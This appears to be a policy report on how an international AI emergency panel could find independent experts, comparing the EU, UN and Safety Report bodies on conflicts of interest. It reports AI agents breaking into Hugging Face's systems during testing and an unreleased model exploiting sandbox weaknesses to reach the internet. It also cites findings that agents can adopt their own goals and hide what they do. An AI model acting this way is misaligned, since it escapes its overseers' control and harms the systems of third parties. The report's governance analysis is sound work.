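By late 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a real case that an AI emergency panel might have had to consider. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

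The companies had told the US government well before they told the public. VandeHei reported that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause this research, partly because they feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

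The public first heard from the government on 2 December, when US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agencies said these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The agencies did not identify the weaknesses, and the companies said they would not publish how or exactly when they made the discoveries.

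Outside experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly to new methods anyway. Their advice was sensible and agreed with what the companies later said. But they had only public information, which did not include the main evidence, so they could not have known whether the companies or the government had understated the danger.

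Outsiders were in a much better position to check the claims in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK result was easy to check because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was subtler, and although a computer-checked proof could help, human experts would still have to confirm that it proved the right statement.

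An emergency panel could easily have found cryptographers to do this in December, since universities have many. Bank and telecoms engineers could have estimated the harm. Most of the cryptographers would have needed only the details of what the models had found, but the people who had those details worked mainly for the companies or the US government.

Even with its knowledge, the government would not have been a neutral source. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Its experts also serve one country, while an international panel would advise many others that use the same encryption. If a laboratory in one country identifies a dangerous virus, scientists elsewhere can usually study samples from their own patients once it spreads. But in December 2026, scientists elsewhere could not examine the unreleased models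 and would have had to rediscover the weaknesses themselves.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argued that cryptographers should be briefed and allowed to talk. He also wanted the government to speak through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency responsible for encryption standards, rather than the NSA. The companies had good reason to be cautious, because a full account of the method could have helped attackers before banks and websites changed their systems. They could have briefed a few outside cryptographers under a confidentiality agreement, but those cryptographers could then have told a panel only what the companies and the government allowed.

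## How do existing AI expert bodies handle conflicts of interest?

The European Union keeps AI companies' employees off its scientific panel on AI. The United Nations lets them join its own panel if they disclose their ties. The group behind the International AI Safety Report takes comments from companies but leaves the text to independent experts. None of these bodies can declare an emergency, but in late 2026 they were the closest models for an AI emergency panel.

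Both panels had to respond to the same events that year. During the summer, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents of its own. Both disclosures were public by 4 August, when a law firm's newsletter, Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), covered them.

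### Who can sit on the EU's panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's rules.

During their two-year term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This covers far more companies than the frontier developers, probably including firms that sell AI software for reading X-rays.

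In other respects the test is lenient. It does not mention shares, former jobs or company grants to an expert's university. Members must instead declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising their objectivity, including the circumstances of close relatives. The words "could affect" also leave room for judgement. Presumably a consultancy counts as a disqualifying contract and an ordinary chatbot subscription doesn't. Early access to an unreleased model, which the developer could withdraw, is harder to classify.

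The European Commission chose the members through an open call. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications opened on 16 June 2025 and the Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. The rules call for one to three members from each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, if suitable people apply. These countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission's published list has 49 members from these countries and 11 from elsewhere, including two from the United States and one from China.

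Most members work at universities, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. The rules allow these backgrounds, and the panel would know much less about AI companies without members like these three. But an evaluator such as Apollo needs developers' cooperation, and the independence test covers the expert's own contracts, so it could miss a contract between a developer and the expert's employer.

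The declarations should help with this, because the AI Office must publish them. The public can read every member's name, CV and declaration of interests, and the Commission has put the biographies and declarations in one file. WHO's list for the 2024 mpox committee offers much less. However, the EU rules do not provide for public comment on candidates before they join.

Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace a member it dismisses. A similar list could help an emergency panel if a conflict of interest came to light when there was little time to find a replacement.

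### How a qualified alert works

The EU panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. The implementing regulation and the text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, set out the procedure:

1. Members find reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.
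2. They draft an alert that gives a contact at the company, the relevant facts and their reasons. They can do this on their own initiative.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all the members, which is 31 of the current 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure online channel, and can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
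6. The AI Office closes the alert or decides to use its powers. It can request information from the company, evaluate the model or request changes. Before using these powers, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.
7. If the AI Office goes ahead, the panel's secretariat consults the chair and appoints three members to advise on the measures.

Unlike WHO's Emergency Committee in 2009, the panel can give advice without being asked. Members who think the AI Office is ignoring a danger can put a warning on record, and the AI Office has to respond. Officials still make the final decision, as they do at WHO.

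An alert needs a majority of all the members, so withdrawing over a conflict of interest has the same effect as voting against. If ten members withdrew from a vote about an OpenAI model, the other 50 would still need 31 votes, or 62 per cent of those taking part. The panel can adopt more detailed procedures for alerts, and it would be sensible to specify in them how recusals count.

Most members may also have to vote without seeing the best evidence. If at least a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Only the rapporteur, who leads the task, and two colleagues may then read them. The other 57 members would have to rely on what those three told them. Limiting access makes sense when the documents describe how to attack a power grid, but it makes those three members' conflicts of interest far more important than anyone else's. The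 Commission chooses the three in consultation with the chair and takes possible conflicts into account.

The procedure could be slow. Suppose that members become worried about a model and take three days to agree on a request for documents. The AI Office takes its full two weeks to approve the request, and the company answers ten days later. The panel then takes three days to vote, and the AI Office takes another two weeks over the alert. The whole process would take about six weeks. These figures are invented, apart from the two-week limits, and the AI Office could move much faster. The panel could also skip the documents and vote on what its members already knew, which would save nearly four weeks but make the alert easier to dismiss.

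### What the EU panel did in 2026

The panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October, more than nine weeks after they became public. It also discussed self-improving AI and whether models were becoming harder to monitor. The members then suggested questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

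The Commission's account of the panel's next meeting, on 23 November, does not mention a qualified alert. That is not necessarily a failure, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and was using its own powers to investigate them. An alert would be more valuable if panel members knew something officials did not. The panel had also existed for only two months when the news broke, and did not meet in person until November.

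A more serious doubt is whether the AI Act covers what happened, because it mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation had raised this question. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considered the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. If she is wrong, the panel could still issue a warning, but the AI Office might have no power to act on it.

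*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reported complaints that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and had given the work too few resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves and that the EU should be able to verify those claims. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but the letter's criticism seems fair, because a panel whose members have no company ties can still reach a wrong conclusion if all its facts come from the company.

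Companies take part in the EU system through a separate body, the Advisory Forum. It has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). One of its two chairs represents commercial views. The scientific panel can also hold hearings with outsiders, including companies, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearings concluded. This is close to the separate consultation that Barbara Mintzes wanted at WHO.

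### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main job is to write an annual report that summarises existing research, but they can also publish shorter "thematic briefs" when they think it necessary. The resolution excludes military uses of AI.

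The Secretary-General ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. He then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, where all member states have a vote. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN. The resolution does not bar employees of AI companies, so a developer could have two of its staff on the panel, as could a university.

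Candidates must disclose all their conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The negotiators strengthened this duty from an earlier draft, which only "encourages" candidates to disclose (United Nations, 2025). But they also dropped the draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, so an expert who is sure that her shares have never influenced her might now see nothing to disclose.

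The resolution does not specify what should happen after a disclosure, and it has no rules on recusal. It does not require the UN to publish what members disclose, only the money given to the panel itself, which may come from private companies. A reader could therefore find out that a developer had paid for the panel's travel, but not necessarily that a member owned shares in that developer.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced the 40 names before the Assembly voted, so governments had some chance to object. But they could not reject individual candidates, because they voted on the whole list. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against.

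### The dispute over company and government ties

Several members of the UN panel work for technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members who work mainly for large US technology companies. It questions whether the UN can protect the panel from those companies' influence, although governments broadly agreed during the negotiations that it should.

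The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, had suggested a stricter approach while states were still negotiating. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a core committee of experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". That would have ruled out all four company employees and probably many people at state laboratories.

The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, and that its own officials do not review or approve the panel's findings. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the UN controls the panel, but it does much less to address the concern about company influence. An employee who serves in a personal capacity still depends on her employer for her salary, and disclosure is of little use to readers if it isn't public.

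Four members out of 40 could not outvote the others, and they may know things that the others don't. How much they add will depend on their jobs. Tadesse's laboratory uses AI for sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN’s AI panel*. That experience is valuable for a report on AI's benefits, but the panel may not learn much from it about how a frontier model behaves in training. The UN could appear to be influenced by industry without gaining much inside knowledge.

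Governments were more worried about each other. Ukraine abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, Inquirer Plus reported. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office had independently reviewed the candidates.

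All three reviewers belong to the UN system and now help run the panel's secretariat, so they were not outsiders, though they may well have judged the candidates fairly. The UN could answer the American complaint more easily if it had explained why it chose each of the 40. Much the same is true of WHO's choices for its Emergency Committees.

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* argues that neither the panel's first report nor its organising documents deal with independence from industry or states. That is slightly too harsh, since the rules limit shared affiliations among members and require them to disclose conflicts of interest. But it is right that nobody has explained how the panel would handle a serious conflict. Britain's representative had asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and manage disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

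### The UN panel's first brief

The UN panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September 2026. That was about seven weeks after the incident became public and more than two weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. The UN panel released the brief unedited as world leaders gathered in New York, so the deadline may have been tied to that gathering.

According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

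These strong words about OpenAI suggest that the technology company employees on the panel did not stop it from criticising a technology company. They are weaker evidence of how the panel would treat an incident at Google or Microsoft. Google competes with OpenAI, while Microsoft has invested heavily in it, so the two companies' employees could have had opposite interests in this case. The panel also had no power to demand documents from OpenAI, so it could explain an incident that OpenAI had disclosed, but would have had no good way to discover one that a company kept secret.

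### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government provides its secretariat and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. He leads independent experts, mostly academics and non-profit researchers, who review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, came out in January 2025, and the second came out in February 2026.

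Governments and companies take part by commenting. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nominated people to an advisory panel for the first edition. Reviewers from industry and civil society also read drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content, so they can accept a company's technical correction while ignoring its complaint about tone.

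One objection is that companies see the findings before the public does and can argue for softer wording in private. The writers can guard against this by rejecting unjustified changes, but readers have to trust that they do. The UN's climate panel addresses this problem by publishing reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. If the Safety Report did the same, readers could see what each company asked for and whether the writers agreed.

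The report is also poorly suited to emergencies. The writers finished the first edition in early December 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. There was no time to revise the text with everyone involved, so Bengio had to describe the results in a separate note. The team has since published shorter updates between editions, but even these take far longer than a few days.

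### Rules for government institutes

Governments' own AI institutes work more closely with developers than any of these panels do. CAISI, the American institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Its employees are subject to the same federal law that keeps FDA committee members away from matters affecting their own finances. Federal ethics rules exempt publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000 when the matter involves particular companies.

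That exception does not cover shares in private companies, so when Anthropic went public in November 2026, it probably became easier for a CAISI employee with a small holding in the company to help test its models. This is slightly odd, because the employee's interest in the company has not changed, although the shares are now easier to sell.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants. They must tell their department about any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and they may need permission to take certain jobs for up to two years after they leave. People on secondment to the civil service normally follow the same standards of conduct. These rules matter because the institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some staff will probably want to work for a developer later.

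Neither government publishes most employees' declarations of interests. Officials can defend this on privacy grounds. An American employee who breaks conflict-of-interest law can also face criminal charges, which is a stronger deterrent than anything the EU or UN panels have. But an international panel that relied on an institute's test results could not check the testers' interests itself.

### The bodies compared

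| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | US and UK institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The European Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The national government |
| Who is barred? | AI providers' employees, and people whose contracts with them could affect their independence | UN employees, and a third person with the same nationality or affiliation | Companies and governments have no control over the text | Staff with significant financial interests, from matters affecting them |
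| What is published, and when? | Names, CVs and declarations, "without undue delay" | Names before appointment; no duty to publish disclosures | Contributors' names, with each edition | Few staff declarations |
| Can developers' staff speak or vote? | They can speak at hearings but not vote | They can be full members | They can comment on drafts | They supply information and access |
| Can it act within days? | It can vote quickly, but the AI Office then has two weeks | Possibly, but its first brief took about seven weeks | No | Yes, if the developer cooperates |

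The EU has the strictest rules on membership and publishes the most, but its panel has a narrower job than an emergency panel would. It warns one regulator about risks to one region, and four-fifths of its members must come from that region. The UN panel has a better claim to speak for the world. It would lose its four company employees if it adopted the EU's rule, but it could surely have filled those places from its more than 2,600 applicants.

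The bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU panel. He also helps lead LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Governments have good reasons to want him, since he is one of the most respected researchers in the field and does not work for a frontier developer. But he has warned for years about losing control of AI, and a sceptic could reasonably object that three apparently independent assessments share an influential author. If a conflict of interest obliged him to withdraw from one of these bodies, the other two would probably have to consider whether he should leave them as well.

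## How could an AI emergency panel find independent experts?

Several published plans for an AI emergency cover what would trigger an international response and what governments should do next. They include little about who would advise on whether there was an emergency, or what those advisers would have to disclose.

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, with AI as a proven or suspected cause, that risks severe cross-border harm and is too much for any one country to handle. He wants the UN to host a coordinator who could convene people quickly, with support from technical experts, law enforcement and disaster specialists. He does not explain who would choose the experts.

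The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest to copying WHO's arrangement. It names the Emergency Committee as the model for a body that could coordinate the suspension of risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. Its table of recommendations does not mention membership. The paper's contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, all of which develop AI models. An emergency panel recruited from the same circles would soon have to decide whether company staff could advise on their employers' products.

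The heads of two frontier developers have also called for independent experts. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants them in a forum alongside government representatives, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American standards body funded by developers, with independent experts on its board. Agreeing that experts should be independent is easier than deciding whether a professor who uses a developer's free computing credits qualifies.

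Good criteria for declaring an emergency would make the choice of members matter a little less, because ties seem to have more influence when experts have to guess. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for AI incidents, based partly on the IHR, and applies them to ten incidents, some with invented variations. Five met the standard for international escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. But someone still has to judge whether AI was a cause and how severe the harm is, and experts with different ties could easily disagree about both.

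### An invented pool of 24 candidates

Suppose a developer reports that one of its unreleased models has escaped from a test and is running on computers outside the company. An international body finds 24 people qualified to advise on whether this is an emergency. Ten work for frontier developers, and four recently left such companies but still own shares in them. Five are academics who receive grants or computing credits from developers, three test models for governments, and two have none of these ties. These numbers are invented, and a real pool could look quite different.

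The table shows what happens as the body adds one exclusion after another.

| Rule | Candidates left | Knowledge the panel loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude nobody | 24 | None |
| Bar developers' current staff | 14 | How unreleased models behave and what the companies' safeguards can do now |
| Also bar recent leavers with shares | 10 | Where a company keeps its evidence, and which of its answers sound incomplete |
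| Also bar academics with developers' funding or credits | 5 | Specialist research on how models work and fail |
| Also bar government evaluators | 2 | Experience of testing models before their release |

Barring current staff removes the most people, but it is the easiest exclusion to defend because their employers have a direct stake in the result and the panel can still ask those staff questions. The four people who left recently are harder to replace. They may know which internal records to request, and they no longer have to please a manager.

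Excluding academics with ties to developers halves the pool, and it treats very different ties alike. It would exclude both a professor who used a small amount of free computing two years ago and one whose laboratory would close without a developer's money.

A rule meant to remove companies' influence would also leave a panel on which most members worked for states. The three government evaluators would go from one in eight of the original candidates to three of the remaining five.

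Five people would also be a very small panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested 15 to 20 technical experts for the central committee of the UN's scientific panel, and WHO's 2024 mpox committee had 16 members. A panel of 16 drawn from this pool would have to include some current company staff, even if it accepted everyone else.

The body could bar only the experts with ties to the developer under review. That would probably keep several of the academics, but the body would need to know whose model is involved. Truby expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, so for the first day or two the body might have to treat ties to any frontier developer as relevant. Ties to other developers could still matter after the body identified the model, because a declaration could lead governments to restrict every developer.

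No AI emergency panel exists, so ideas about how to enlarge the pool of independent experts have to be inferred from other bodies and from how AI companies work. The most useful approach is probably to bar AI companies' current staff from membership, give people who recently left those companies a way to qualify, and judge academics' ties to the companies by their size and kind.

### Checking people before an emergency

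The convening body could do much of this work in advance. It could keep a roster of experts divided by kind of emergency, such as cyberattacks, AI help with biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. It could also publish each expert's interests when they join and give the public time to comment, which WHO doesn't do for its own roster.

This would be fairly cheap. If the roster had 150 people and each check took two working days a year, the checks would take 300 days, or the time of one or two officials. (These figures are invented too.)

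The body may also get some warning of which experts it will need. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to estimate when they might build a model beyond their highest risk tier. If authorities shared these estimates, the body could recruit biologists or security specialists before it needed them.

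A roster could also help its members learn to work together. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends using existing channels between technical experts and policymakers, and cites the response to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017. People who have already worked together on an exercise will probably be quicker to tell each other when a company's explanation makes no sense.

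A roster would go out of date quickly. An academic with no ties in January might be consulting for a developer by June, and a developer could shrink the roster by hiring its members. Members should therefore have to report changes to their ties within a week or two, and the body would still need to ask them a few questions before each emergency meeting.

### Selling shares and waiting

People who recently left an AI developer could qualify by selling their shares in it and waiting a fixed period. They should sell when they join the roster. If an expert sold shares in a developer the day before the panel declared an emergency, she would avoid a loss that other investors suffered, and people would reasonably ask what she had known. A rule requiring her to sell at that point would make the problem worse.

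Experts would bear most of the cost of selling their shares, because they would pay tax on the sale and miss any later rise in the price. Some might not find a buyer because their former employer isn't publicly listed. The body could let these experts answer questions without joining the panel.

Waiting also makes an expert's knowledge less current. Someone who left a developer a year ago may never have seen the model that caused the emergency. This is a serious objection to long waiting periods, so six months would probably be a better compromise than two years. The body would also need to ask the company to release the expert from any confidentiality agreement for the panel's work.

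With a fixed waiting period, former staff would at least know when they could serve. Without one, officials can treat an old job as a permanent bar. Kahn reported that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Governments will probably struggle to recruit people who understand frontier models if any past job at a developer can disqualify them.

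These rules could make a large difference to the invented pool. Suppose all four leavers sold their shares and waited, and three of the five academics had only small credits that had expired. Those seven could join the three government evaluators and the two people without ties on a panel of 12, none of whom currently worked for a developer.

### Public money for posts and computing

Governments could reduce the number of academics with ties to developers by paying for long-term research posts and the computing those researchers need to study large models. In a hypothetical program, thirty posts at $300,000 a year each would cost $9 million a year, and the computing could easily cost more than the salaries.

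Computing power is also unevenly distributed. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries account for roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Researchers elsewhere would often have to rent it abroad, perhaps from a company that also develops frontier models. A publicly funded professor who takes no grants from developers could therefore still depend on one to run her experiments.

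Developers could pay for these posts through a compulsory levy, like the one PACE suggested for drug companies. Hassabis's standards body would depend on developers more directly. According to Kahn, Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. A levy would reduce this problem if a law set the amount and an independent research council distributed the money, though developers could still lobby to have the levy cut.

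Public money creates a different kind of dependence, because a researcher whose government funds her post may hesitate to embarrass it. Combining money from several governments would help somewhat. The more practical objection is that training specialists and building computing centres takes years, so money committed now would do very little for an emergency next year.

### Guaranteed access to models

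Evaluators would be more useful to a panel if developers could not refuse them access. American testing now depends largely on developers' cooperation. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) described a voluntary framework under which officials might get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Hassabis also wants companies to submit models at least 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. In Kahn's article, Yoshua Bengio said this was not enough because he wanted a clear plan for making the system mandatory.

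Access shortly before release would also come too late for some dangers. Kahn described an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post its results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the results. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A panel would need evaluators who could examine models in internal use, because a model can cause harm before its developer plans to sell it.

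This kind of access would be expensive. Governments would need secure premises, laws that require access, and staff who could earn much more at a developer. Companies would also have reason to fear leaks, since a stolen model could be worth a lot to a competitor or a foreign government.

The best-placed evaluators usually work for a government, and their loyalties are the main drawback of this option. An American evaluator may know that a weakness affects foreign hospitals but be unable to say so because her government wants to keep it secret. A Chinese evaluator could be in the same position. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposes strengthening CAISI as the main American institution for frontier safety. That might well improve American oversight, but it would not give a panel in Geneva any right to CAISI's results.

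A panel could reduce the problem by taking evaluators from several countries and asking each to declare what their government forbids them to discuss. Rival governments would still be reluctant to share their best information, and some may not send anyone. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The countries listed include China and Britain but not the United States, where developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

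Evaluators outside government have fewer national obligations, but they usually need developers' goodwill to test models. A legal right to test would remove much of that dependence. They would still need income from sources other than the companies they test.

### People who know the harm

Experts from other fields can judge how a power cut would affect hospitals, or whether banks could switch to manual payments, so a panel does not need 16 specialists in frontier models. These experts from other fields may also have evidence that developers lack. Gomez and colleagues found cases in which a developer could see its model's dangerous behaviour but not the resulting harm, because that happened outside the company's systems.

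Other fields also have experience investigating failures. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said in a United Nations statement that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but that these practices may not be enough for more capable AI agents.

The mix of fields on a panel can affect what it looks for. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the UN panel for treating the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions. They saw a failure of corporate oversight. Both could be true, since a badly aligned model can do more damage when a company supervises it poorly. But an air accident investigator would probably have asked sooner who approved the test and what they had checked.

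Recruiting such people would mostly take time, because they would need briefings on how the models work, ideally before an emergency. More seriously, they may be unable to tell whether a developer's account of its model is right. They would then defer to the few AI specialists on the panel, who are also the members most likely to have ties to developers. Members of the WHO committee may have deferred to its influenza specialists in the same way in 2009.

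The panel could limit this by dividing its advice into two parts. The AI specialists would say how likely it was that the model could do what the evidence suggested. The whole panel would then judge how much harm could follow and whether the situation amounted to an emergency. Readers could then see which part of the advice depended on a handful of people.

### Questioning developers' staff

The ten company employees in the example could still help the panel by explaining the model and answering questions, then leaving before the members discuss what to advise. Similarly, IARC keeps its invited specialists out of the final evaluation, and the NTSB keeps manufacturers out of its analysis. The panel could arrange this within hours and with little effort.

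The developer would still control most of the facts. It could send its most reassuring engineer, choose which test results to show and leave out the experiment that went wrong. The panel might never notice. Several precautions would make this harder:

- The panel, not the company, chooses whom to question, and includes the people who ran the tests.
- Staff give important answers in writing, and the company states which relevant records it has withheld.
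- Engineers from a rival developer say whether the answers are technically plausible, without seeing trade secrets.
- Employees can contact the panel privately, with legal protection against dismissal.
- The company may correct factual errors in a draft but doesn't see the conclusions.

None of these would work very well against a company determined to hide something. The panel would need some authority that could demand documents and punish false answers, as a court or regulator can. The problems with current preparations listed by The Future Society (2026) include the difficulty of encouraging companies to disclose incidents and response capacity that exists "on paper only". It would help if a report did not count as an admission of wrongdoing, a principle already in the EU's code of practice.

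If members discover after the staff have left that they misunderstood something, they could call an engineer back to answer a specific question and record that they did so. This is slower than keeping the engineer in the room, but it gives her less chance to influence the members' conclusions.

### What should the panel publish?

A panel could be open about its members while keeping dangerous technical details secret. The table gives a suggested starting point for each of the four things that WHO's critics often treated as the same thing.

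| | Publish at once | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Names | All members and advisers, with the reason for choosing each | Names that would put someone in danger, for a fixed period |
| Interests | Jobs, grants, credits, model access, shares by size, confidentiality terms and major donors to the expert's organisation | Addresses, relatives' names and exact personal wealth |
| Deliberations | The advice, its reasons, unattributed disagreements and any recusals | Who said what |
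| Evidence | A summary, how certain the members are, and what they asked for but did not get | Details that would help an attacker, until the danger has passed |

Including donors in the disclosures would cover ties that an expert may not think of as her own. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the UN's scientific panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. His article appeared four days after the panel published its assessment of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The links do not show that the assessment was biased, but readers could have judged it better if they had known about them when they first read it.

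Members should also say what evidence they could not see. If a developer refused to hand over its test records, the panel could publish the refusal without revealing anything an attacker could use. Publishing refusals would also give developers a reason to cooperate, because customers and governments would want to know what was in the records.

Publishing even a summary of the evidence would sometimes be dangerous. In a case like the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, the panel could publish only the recommended action, such as replacing a type of encryption, and set a date for deciding whether to release more. It would still have no good reason to hide which of its members owned shares in the companies involved.

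### When could the panel withhold its members' names?

The panel should normally publish its experts' names when it announces its first meeting. Doing so carries four main risks, and secrecy reduces some of them much more than others.

Threats are the best reason to delay naming the experts. Criminals using an AI model in a continuing attack might go after the people deciding how to stop it, and an angry crowd online could frighten members and their families. A specific threat of violence is a reason to keep members' names secret for a while, whereas ordinary abuse is a reason to give them security advice and help with the media, which some of WHO's experts requested after 2009.

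The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason to keep members' names secret. A developer that lost billions after a declaration might sue the panel's members, but their names would have to come out eventually. Legal immunity and a promise to pay members' legal costs would protect them better than a few weeks of secrecy. If the panel belonged to the UN, its members could probably have immunity for what they said and wrote in that role, as other experts on UN missions do.

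Secrecy would also do little to protect members from pressure by states, which could probably find out some of the names anyway, as they could in 2009. Publishing the names would make such pressure easier to spot, because colleagues and journalists could ask why a member had suddenly resigned or changed her public position.

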